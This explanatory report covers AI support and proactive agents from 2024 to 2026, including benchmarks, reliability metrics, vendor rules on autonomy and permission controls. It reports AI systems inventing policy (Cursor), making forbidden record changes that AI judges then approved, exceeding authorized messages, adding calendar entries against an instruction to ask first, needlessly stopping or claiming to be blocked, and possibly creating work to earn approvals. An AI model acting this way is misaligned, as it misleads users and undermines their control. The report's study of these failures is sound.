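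In a February 2024 press release, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers resolved their errands in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as with human agents. The company expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

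The number of conversations shows only how much customers used the assistant, and the shorter times may partly reflect easier questions, if people with complicated problems went to human agents. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, since people tend to write again when an answer hasn't helped. But the company published these figures itself, after one month, without enough detail for outsiders to check them.

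In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, although news coverage often described the change as a reversal, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Siemiatkowski's remarks give reason to doubt that quality had held up across all of Klarna's support, but they do not show that the assistant handled routine questions badly.

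### Who answers for a wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused because of that policy.

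In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one against the other. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

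The tribunal rejected the excuse Shneiderman had warned about in the 1990s, that the computer was to blame. Its decision does not bind other courts, and it provides no evidence about the accuracy of language models because the airline never told the tribunal what kind of software it was using.

The makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a similar problem in April 2025. The editor was logging some users out whenever they switched computers. One wrote to the support address and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device as a security feature. "Sam" was an AI system that had made up the policy. Programmers often work on several machines, and after the user posted the reply online, others said they were canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologized, blamed the logouts on a change to the login system,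 and said the company would label AI replies in future.

Unlike Air Canada's customer, who knew that the answer came from a chatbot, Cursor's customer had no reason to suspect it. Cursor's own figures might not have shown the error either, because the customer had asked a question and received a clear, prompt answer. If the customer had canceled without complaining, Cursor could have counted the case as closed.

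### Closed cases and solved problems

Later deployments have the same measurement problem. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product that builds support agents for large companies, and reported results from OpenAI's own English-language telephone line. The agent can verify callers, look up their accounts and take approved actions. OpenAI says the agent resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help, and that within weeks it met or exceeded the standards the company uses to grade human support staff. Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, suggested improvements based on past calls, and handoffs to human staff fell by 15 percentage points in ten days.

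OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it decides that an issue is resolved, or report how many callers phoned again. A fall in handoffs could mean that the agent solved more problems, or that it transferred fewer of the callers it could not help. OpenAI also named a bank, an airline group and a telecommunications company as early users, but described them as exploring or testing the product and gave no results for them.

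A company can close a support case without solving the customer's problem. Suppose 1,000 people call an automated support line and 750 of the calls end without a transfer to a human. If 90 of those callers phone again about the same problem and another 60 give up, the automated agent has solved 600 cases, or 60%, but the company can still report that it resolved 75%. To measure the lower rate, the company would have to track repeat calls for several weeks and ask a sample of customers who didn't call back what happened.

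Reading the conversations can also miss failures. If an agent writes "your refund is on its way" but never issues the refund, the transcript still looks fine. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations to compare a language model's verdict on each transcript with a check of the final database against the correct result. The two agreed in only 56.2% of cases, even though the model repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change to the records. The model approved at least ten of these, and a stronger model approved six. A simple rule that compared whether a change should have occurred with whether one did caught all 11.

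That rule relied on the researcher knowing in advance which changes each case called for. A shop owner running a live business doesn't know the right answer to tomorrow's email, but she can have ordinary code compare the replies with the records, for example by listing every customer who was promised a refund and has no matching payment.

Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found the same weakness in a Microsoft test of 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, car insurance and technical support. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither the final message nor the list of tools used reliably showed whether the agent had succeeded. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, explains that the test therefore grades agents on the records they leave behind. Microsoft has since used such checks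 as rewards for training agents, as Jaloza (2026) describes in *ThinkingBox*.

Support agents also need to recognize problems they cannot solve and pass them to a person. Princeton University reports that recent models' stated confidence is closer on average to their actual success rate, but that the models have not consistently improved at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they will not. An agent with this weakness will transfer some easy cases and keep some that it should have handed over.

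### Succeeding every time

An agent that solves a problem for one customer may fail when the next customer asks the same thing. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over a set of tasks. Researchers who test code-writing models often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That is reasonable when a programmer can run automatic tests and keep the version that works, but a customer who receives the wrong refund can't choose from several attempts.

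To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers run it n times and count the successes, c. They then divide the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes by the number of ways to choose k attempts from all n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, and only one contains two failures. Its pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or 54%, and its pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

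Small failure rates add up quickly over many runs. If a nightly routine succeeds 95% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The owner can expect one or two failures a month. For a 95% chance of a month without failures, the routine would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Real runs are rarely so independent, and test results reflect this. An outdated returns policy in the saved prompt will spoil every run that depends on it, while an easy job may succeed every night for a year.

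| Test | System | Success in one attempt | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Under 25% over 8 attempts |
| Microsoft's business tasks, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% over 20 attempts |
| Microsoft's business tasks, August 2026 | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% over 20 attempts |

Claude Opus 5 succeeds on 66.5% of single attempts and completes 47.5% of tasks 20 times in a row, so it handles nearly half of the tasks very consistently and fails often on most of the rest. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is only nine points behind on a single attempt but 30 points behind over 20. An owner would learn more from a few trial runs of Opus 5 than of Kimi-K3, because a job that Opus 5 completes several times is probably one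 it can do reliably.

The measure suits a routine that does much the same job each night, but the cases in a support inbox vary. If Opus 5 had to complete 20 different tasks drawn at random from Microsoft's set, its chance of getting all 20 right would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. The single-attempt score is therefore more useful than pass^20 for judging a support agent that handles varied requests.

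### How the scores have changed

In 2024 GPT-4o completed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35.2% of its airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of the failed retail tasks. In just over half, the agent used or gave wrong information, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a long list. In about a quarter, it made the wrong decision. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allowed the exchange tool to be used only once per order, but the agent exchanged the first item alone and then could not exchange the second. In most of the remaining failures, the agent completed only some parts of a request.

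Recent models do much better. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested them on an updated English version of the benchmark and a Japanese version with corrected tasks. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81.3% of the shop tasks and 87.3% of the airline tasks. In Japanese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best overall results of the commercial models, completing 84.5% of the shop tasks, 90.7% of the airline tasks and 99.4% of the telephone-support tasks, which the benchmark's developers had added later. These figures are averages of single attempts, not pass^k scores.

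Faults in the test explain part of the remaining gap. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the English shop and airline tasks were invalid, for instance because the customer never said which of several cards to use and the agent had to guess. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1%. The original test had more faults. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for it lists problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so faulty tasks probably contributed to GPT-4o's low score in 2024.

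The researchers also found a scoring error that made weak models look strong. The software treated an empty reply as a technical fault and left the attempt out of the average. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave empty replies in half of its airline attempts but still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. A company that leaves abandoned chats out of its resolution rate would make the same mistake.

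*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that simulates a bank whose rules are spread over about 700 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. In results published in March 2026, the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks, and none completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts. Even when given every relevant document, the best model reached 39.7%, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since recorded 51.3% on these tasks for Qwen3.8 Max. In September 2026, it replaced them in its main index with 657 tasks across several business applications, where breaking a safety rule reduces a task's score to zero.

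Other recent tests fall between these extremes. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), sixteen systems completed between 64% and 84% of 555 tasks that involved updating customer records. The leading systems had similar totals but differed sharply in cost and in which business areas they handled reliably. In *E-Bench* (2026), which gives no credit for partly correct changes, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks, but succeeded in all three on only 58.8%.

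All of these tests start with an agent that people have already set up. Wu's prediction that Claude will set up automations by itself depends on a different skill. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to it. The benchmark gives AI systems a business's records, existing code, a limited budget and a simulated client with requirements, has them build a complete customer-service agent, and tests each agent on simulated customers. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the trials, while agents designed by human experts passed 82.2%. Building a whole support system is much harder than writing an hourly inbox routine, so the result probably understates how well Claude would do in the mug shop.

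## Language models that look for unstated needs, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Google Now, a language model can read an unfamiliar email thread and suggest something that nobody planned for. Since 2024, researchers have been testing how well models find people's unstated needs. The newest models find most of the outstanding work in a simulated office, but they are worse at judging when to leave someone alone and how much to do.

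### From signals to an offer

An assistant needs signals about what a user is doing before it can infer an unstated need. For *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded people's keyboard and mouse use, the web pages they visited and the programming tools they used. A language model then rewrote the log as ordinary sentences.

The assistant's model has to use such signals to infer what the person is doing. The same few taps on a phone might mean someone is booking a trip or only comparing prices. *Act2Intention* (2026) provides data for training and testing models on this task, with more than 700,000 actions and 72,511 intentions across 52 apps.

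The model then predicts what the person will need, sometimes from a single detail. In an example from *ProactBench* (2026), a user asks what usually goes into a design review package for a small streetscape project and mentions that the coordinator is absent. The absence suggests that nobody is looking after the schedule, which a model would miss if it only answered the question.

A proactive assistant also needs a way to decide whether and when to speak. Horvitz's rule covers the choice between acting, asking and staying silent. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) also separates when an agent does the work from when it presents the result. For example, an agent could draft a summary overnight and mention it the next morning. Claude Tag needs similar judgment in a Slack channel, where one message can interrupt a whole team.

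If the assistant acts, it can suggest a task or carry it out. The user's response is then evidence about what to offer next time.

### Counting false alarms and missed needs

Suppose the mug shop's assistant considers sending a message at 1,000 moments, and the owner needs help at 20 of them. The assistant offers help at 90% of those 20 moments and sends an unneeded message at 5% of the others.

| | Assistant speaks | Assistant stays silent | Total |
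|---|---|---|---|
| Owner needs help | 18 useful messages | 2 missed needs | 20 |
| Owner does not need help | 49 false alarms | 931 quiet moments | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of real needs that the assistant catches, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision, the share of its messages that are useful, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. The assistant rarely sends a false alarm at any given quiet moment, but there are so many quiet moments that most of its messages are still false alarms. For half of its messages to be useful, it would have to send false alarms at fewer than 2% of quiet moments.

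Accuracy, the share of all moments that the assistant handles correctly, makes the problem hard to see. This assistant's accuracy is 94.9%, but software that never sent a message would score 98%. Researchers often also report an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). This assistant's F1 score is about 41%.

Precision also depends on how often the owner needs help. If the owner needed help at 500 of the 1,000 moments, the same assistant would send 450 useful messages and only 25 false alarms, a precision of 95%. A test in which half the moments call for help can therefore make an assistant look much less annoying than it would be in daily use.

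The net benefit also depends on how much time each useful message saves. If a useful message saves the owner four minutes and a false alarm wastes one, she saves 72 minutes and loses 49, a net gain of 23 minutes. If a useful message saves only two minutes, she ends up 13 minutes worse off.

### Training a model to predict acceptance

Lu and colleagues wanted a model that would offer help when the user would accept it and otherwise say nothing. They counted a decision as correct if the user accepted the model's offer, or if the model stayed silent when the user needed no help.

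The researchers trained a second model to judge offers of help so that people wouldn't have to review every one. Nine language models proposed tasks, and three people labeled each of a selection of the proposals as acceptable or not. The labelers could also reject every proposal if they thought the user needed no help. The researchers used 1,640 labeled entries to train a small version of Llama, Meta's open model. Its F1 score on 120 other entries was 91.8%. GPT-4o, without this training, judged poorly because it approved almost everything. It never agreed with the labelers in cases where an assistant had offered unneeded help.

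The researchers then trained two small models to make the offers, using 6,790 events from coding, writing and daily life. A language model had generated these events, using the recordings as a guide. They tested the two models on 233 events from real computer use, and the trained judge stood in for the user.

GPT-4o had a recall of 98%, but the judge accepted only 48% of its offers. Training Qwen2-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised its precision, the share of its offers that the judge accepted, from 44.0% to 49.8%. Its F1 score rose from 60.7% to 66.5%, the highest in the test. These models are now old, but the experiment also showed how hard it is to reduce unwanted offers without missing more needs. When GPT-4o could revise its offers after feedback from the judge, the unwanted share fell from 52% to 45%, but its recall fell from 98% to 57%.

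Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models on real activity in *ProAgentBench*. Participants, mostly students, let software take a screenshot every second, which produced more than 500 hours of recordings. The researchers counted each time someone turned to an AI chatbot as a moment of need, and asked models to predict these moments from the previous five minutes. Of six models without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate at 64.4%, with 60.8% precision and 81.1% recall.

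Those three figures imply that half of the test moments involved a real need, and that the model also offered help in about 52% of the others. At the same rates, 1,000 moments with 20 real needs would produce about 16 useful offers and more than 500 false alarms. The false alarm rate should be lower on an ordinary day, because the researchers deliberately chose moments without a need that resembled moments with one. But the model's 60.8% precision is still a poor guide to how often its offers would be useful on such a day.

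Real examples were much better for training than generated ones. Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of generated examples raised it only to 62.1%. Part of the reason may be that people turned to chatbots in bursts separated by long gaps, while a language model choosing when they would do so spread the times more evenly.

This test covered only needs that people had already noticed, since they had opened a chatbot. An owner who had not spotted the pattern of cracked mugs would not have asked about it.

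### Finding work in someone's documents

The evidence for an unnoticed problem may be scattered across many messages. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a test of 1,000 cases about fictional office workers based on real LinkedIn profiles. Each case contained one problem, such as missing documentation, hidden among about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. The model had to find the relevant documents, identify the problem and its cause, choose the one action out of about 25 that would solve it, and fill in details such as the recipient.

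GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models at the time, scored highest, with 40% on the final action. When they failed to identify a problem, they most often got the cause wrong, as GPT-5 did in 72% of its errors at this stage. GPT-5 also often blamed the wrong person. Once a model had identified the problem, it seldom chose the wrong type of action, but it often left out or misstated an essential detail.

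Three people scored an average of 71% on identifying problems and 67% on choosing actions. They worked from a much shorter version of the material, with the irrelevant documents removed and the others summarized, so their scores cannot be fairly compared with the models'. The scores still suggest that the tasks made sense and that much of the difficulty came from the volume of material.

Every PROBE case contained a problem, so the test could not measure how often an assistant would report a problem when there was none.

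*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a newer test that includes a large amount of material requiring no action. The test simulated a company with email, chats, calendars, files and business records. For a given employee and date, an agent listed the work the person still owed. In separate sessions, it then carried out each task it had correctly listed, and the researchers scored it mainly on what had changed in the company's systems. They tested 17 models three times on the same 120 tasks. The employee had not asked the agent for anything, but someone had usually asked the employee to do the work, so most of the needs were written down.

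| Model | Precision in finding tasks | Recall in finding tasks | Score on tasks found | Score on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7% | 97.0% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.5% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 98.9% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 50.3% | 47.1% | 23.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task, but in 41% of its attempts to carry one out, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 7%. Agents in the simulation had advance permission for every action and got no second attempt, so they lost credit when they stopped. Some models stopped because they mistook two separate requests about the same account for conflicting rules. A shop owner might welcome a question before a refund goes out, so GPT-6.1 Sol's low score does not necessarily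 make it a worse assistant.

Across all 17 models, 60% of the false alarms were requests that the employee had already dealt with, and 28% were requests to a colleague. xAI's Grok 4.7 reopened about 68 finished requests per run. These errors did not lower its overall score, because the researchers let agents carry out only the real tasks. In the mug shop, the same mistake could lead to a customer being refunded twice.

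### Speaking too early and doing too much

An assistant can identify a real need and still offer help the person doesn't want. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 scenarios from the lives of 50 fictional people. At each moment, a model could look up records and then remind the person of something, prepare a draft, take an action or do nothing. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 of the responses.

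Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share of acceptable responses, 72.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8%. Of the 3,575 responses the annotators rejected, 61% came too early, went too far, or both. Early responses were almost three times as common as late ones.

The two leading models were also among those that intervened least, each staying silent about 30% of the time. Pei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same 623 moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervention rate was 29 percentage points higher. As a result, it gained 5.9 points in acceptable interventions but lost 20.7 points in acceptable silences, so its overall score was almost 15 points lower.

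When Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent and annotators accepted that decision, it had run almost 17 commands on average. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the model had opened a relevant file or database record, compared with 41% when it had not.

A model could exceed what the person had authorized even after reading the instructions. In one scenario, the person had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 also found the restriction but added a name, a location and a request, which the annotator judged excessive.

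Only one annotator judged each response, on behalf of a fictional person, and the annotators had similar backgrounds. Other people might judge the responses differently. The simulation also started afresh at each moment, so the scores don't measure the effect of repeated interruptions.

### What interruptions do to people

Most methods for evaluating software were developed for systems that wait for a request. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), a review, points out that these methods often overlook timing and the user's sense of control. Studies with real users can measure both, and programmers have been the most common subjects.

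In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python programs for 40 minutes. Each student spent half the time with an ordinary chatbot and half with one of three assistants that also made unrequested suggestions. All the assistants used GPT-4o.

| Proactive assistant | Increase in tasks completed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three suggestions, usually at least 20 seconds apart | 18% | 90% |
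| The same, with a button to preview the change in the code | 12% | 80% |
| Up to five suggestions, after waits as short as 5 seconds | 12% | 47% |

Students completed more tasks even with the assistant that interrupted most often, but fewer than half preferred it, and some called it "distracting" and "annoying". They opened more of its suggestions than students with the version that interrupted less, but copied fewer into their code, though neither difference was statistically significant. Several students wanted to choose when suggestions appeared. One worried that constant suggestions would leave people with a poor understanding of their own code.

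Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the proactive assistants had access to the students' code, so some of the gain may have come from that access. The study cannot separate this effect from the benefit of offering help unprompted.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a coding assistant with 18 programmers. One version waited for requests. Another offered help and edited the code on its own initiative, which made people more efficient but disrupted their work and left them unsure what the AI was doing. The third took the same initiative, but it showed where the AI was working with a visible cursor and let people hold conversations beside the relevant lines of code. These additions reduced the disruption and made the AI's activity easier to follow, but some participants still felt that they understood less of the finished program.

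The best moment to interrupt seems to be the end of a piece of work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports on a five-day field study with 229 unrequested interventions. Programmers engaged with 52% of the interventions that appeared as they were committing changes (saving finished work to the project's history). They engaged with 31% of those that appeared just after they had declined an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. Engagement at commits stayed steady all week, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so people who disliked the interruptions may have stopped using the tool.

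Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to judge written scenarios about assistants. Participants accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with their current work. They accepted help 98% of the time when the assistant worked during a break, such as overnight, even though they would have to correct the result in the morning. This suggests that many people would rather fix a flawed draft later than lose their concentration.

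Participants' trust in an assistant did not fully recover after it ignored an instruction to ask first. In one scenario, a language student tells an assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The assistant asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking. The session is correct and conflicts with nothing. When participants read about an assistant that behaved well, overstepped and then behaved well again, their average trust started at 4.43 out of 5 and recovered only to 3.43. They were reading about someone else's assistant, so their trust in their own might fall by a different amount.

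### Whether an accepted suggestion helps

Companies can easily record whether a user accepts a suggestion, but acceptance is an imperfect measure of benefit. In the experiment with 65 students, some suggestions may have helped without being accepted. For example, a student may read a suggestion to test the code, dismiss it, and write the test by hand. On the system-building tasks, a third of the programs students wrote with a proactive assistant included tests, compared with 13% of those written with the ordinary chatbot.

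People can also accept suggestions that don't help, whether because of approval fatigue or because a suggestion distracts them, as in the Lumière experiment.

Replacing the user with an AI judge adds another source of error. Oh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 matched the simulated user's preferred degree of initiative only 52% of the time, yet AI judges rated its competence 4.6 out of 5. If a company trained an assistant on ratings from judges like these, or like the untrained GPT-4o that approved nearly every offer, the assistant could learn to overstep without losing any reward.

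A model that learns to maximize accepted suggestions could also create the work it then offers to do. Suppose the mug shop's assistant suggests asking last month's 200 customers whether they are happy with their mugs, and the owner agrees. Forty customers reply. The assistant drafts 40 answers, and the owner spends a minute reading and approving each one. The assistant has recorded 41 accepted suggestions, and the owner has spent 40 minutes on emails that would not otherwise have existed. The survey may still have been worthwhile if it revealed a problem with the mugs, but the number of accepted suggestions would be the same if it hadn't.

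Lu and colleagues' scoring gives some protection because it credits a correct silence as much as an accepted offer, whereas a company that counted only accepted suggestions would give silence no credit. None of these experiments found a model that had learned to create work, but most were unlikely to reveal one because they tested each moment separately or ended after a few simulated days. The risk would be greater if a company trained an assistant on months of responses from the same users, because its earlier suggestions would affect what those users needed later.

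A better measure is how much work the person has left to do. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) introduces a test that uses 200 simulated scenarios to check whether early help reduces the user's later effort. With real users, a company could withhold a random half of the assistant's suggestions and compare the results. For the mug shop, it could choose at random which weeks the assistant makes suggestions, then compare the owner's hours on email and the number of unresolved complaints. If the weeks with suggestions bring more approved drafts but no reduction in hours or unresolved complaints, the assistant is probably creating some of the work it does.

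## Rules and approval checks for unrequested actions, 2025 to 2026

An assistant that finds real work can still do too much of it, which is a common reason for rejected responses in HALO. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to follow written rules about initiative and by adding checks to the harness that can stop an action after the model has decided to take it.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the owner of the mug shop asks her assistant to tidy her calendar. It finds a past-due reminder to pay $480 to the company that makes her boxes. The assistant can also read her email and use her payment account, and it finds an invoice but no receipt. It could ignore the invoice, mention it, prepare a payment for her to approve, or pay it.

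### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on websites, OpenAI added two principles to it for such systems, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. An agent should act only within a "scope of autonomy" that the user has agreed to. It should limit the side effects of its actions and tell the user about them.

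In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) said a scope should define which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. The user can agree to a scope in conversation or by choosing a product with well-understood limits. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and, before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The assistant may never act outside the scope without first asking for a wider one, even when the action seems to be in the user's best interest.

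Under these rules, the assistant should tell the owner about the invoice and leave it unpaid. A request to tidy a calendar does not cover spending money or emailing the supplier to promise payment. OpenAI lists both purchases and sent emails as side effects.

If the assistant deletes the old reminder, the owner may lose the only thing prompting her to pay. OpenAI prefers actions that are easy to reverse, and in its inbox cleanup example, the assistant offers to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. It is less clear whether the assistant should have searched her email for the invoice, because a scope is supposed to cover access to data as well as actions.

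OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since then, and on October 29, 2026 it reorganized the document around five values. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in practice. One difference is that the principle on side effects moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although according to an AI model consulted for the comparison, it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

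In the new text, OpenAI also asks its models to consider how the user might respond to information or consequences she has overlooked, but not to treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Suppose the owner has paid the box company on time for 24 months in a row. The assistant could predict with some confidence that she would approve the payment, but it would still have to ask. She might have told the supplier by phone that she is withholding the money because the last batch of boxes was too thin.

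Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The invoice would be a difficult case if the owner had told the assistant to "take care of the bills" before a vacation in March and never mentioned it again. She may have meant only that week, or she may be relying on the assistant to keep paying. Asking is sensible because it takes her only a few seconds to answer, while a mistaken payment could weaken her position in a dispute.

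### Anthropic's framework and constitution

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) puts more weight on how much is at stake. It calls for people to keep control of how an agent pursues their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". In its example, an agent that manages expenses notices that a company is spending too much on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations. In the invoice case, the assistant has likewise noticed something useful but should leave the decision to the owner.

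Anthropic also described how an agent could go beyond a vague request. An agent asked to "organize my files" might delete files it identifies as duplicates and rearrange all the folders. It would be trying to help, but would have too little information about how the person used those files.

The two companies' rules could lead to different results for a small action. Suppose the assistant leaves the invoice unpaid but adds a new reminder for the next morning. The owner can easily delete the reminder, so adding it fits within Anthropic's framework. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the assistant should ask first unless adding reminders counts as tidying. A test based on stakes avoids requiring approval for such minor actions, but someone has to judge the stakes. A $480 payment is trivial for an airline but could matter a great deal to a mug shop, and Anthropic's framework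 does not give an amount at which a decision becomes serious.

In April 2026, Anthropic distinguished gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. The assistant may be able to check the owner's records to see whether she has paid the invoice, but only she can decide whether to pay it now. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic says that Claude's constitution, a document it uses to shape the model's behavior, favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Claude should therefore bring up the invoice and ask the owner what she wants to do.

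Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Both lead to the same answer for the unpaid invoice. Character is more useful in situations no rule covers, but a user can more easily check whether a model followed a specific rule.

Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Asking does little harm in this case because the assistant can finish the calendar and mention the invoice at the end, without waiting for an answer.

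Neither company can guarantee that its models will follow its rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow them. In HALO, Claude Opus 5.5 found a restriction on what it could send and then sent more than the restriction allowed.

### Approval prompts and standing permissions

A harness can enforce a limit without relying on the model's judgment. In Anthropic's web and desktop apps, users can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The mug shop owner could let Claude edit her calendar freely but require approval for payments. If Claude then tried to pay the invoice, she would see a prompt before any money moved, though this would protect her only if she read it.

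OpenAI warned in its 2025 Spec that too narrow a scope could get users into the habit of confirming everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%.

Even careful people can have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands are safe and useful, a careful person will approve 97 of them. But carelessness seems more likely given Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a plan for the whole job before starting. Users evidently think harder about a plan than about one command in a long series, although many may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger.

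Many users avoid the prompts by giving standing permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because Claude can write a Python program to do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" is probably thinking about the command on the screen, but the permission also covers commands Claude writes later.

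A scheduled task can extend one approval even further, because the software repeats the work unattended. Suppose the owner approves a routine that can pay refunds of up to $25 without asking. If one refund request arrives every three hours, her approval covers up to 240 refunds in a 30-day month, worth up to $6,000. If the prefilled form sets the limit at $250 and she overlooks it, her approval covers up to $60,000. The form would show her only the limit for each refund.

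OpenAI's 2025 Spec partly addresses this problem by requiring every scope to include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggested recording each scope in a standard form, with fields for the tools allowed, the latest time and the maximum cost. If the refund routine expired after 30 days and could pay out no more than $500 in total, the owner would know the most she could lose before she next had to look at it, which she couldn't work out from a limit on each refund alone.

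### A second model as reviewer

Software can also check actions while the user is away. In March 2026, Anthropic released a test version of auto mode for Claude Code to customers on its Team plan. Until then, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, so people could not start a large task and walk away. Some turned off all the checks instead. Auto mode was meant to be safer than that while interrupting less often than the default.

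Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode sorts Claude's actions. Actions that only read or search files go ahead immediately, as do actions the user has narrowly permitted, such as running a program that formats code. Claude can also edit files inside the project, where programmers can inspect and undo the changes. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands run without review.

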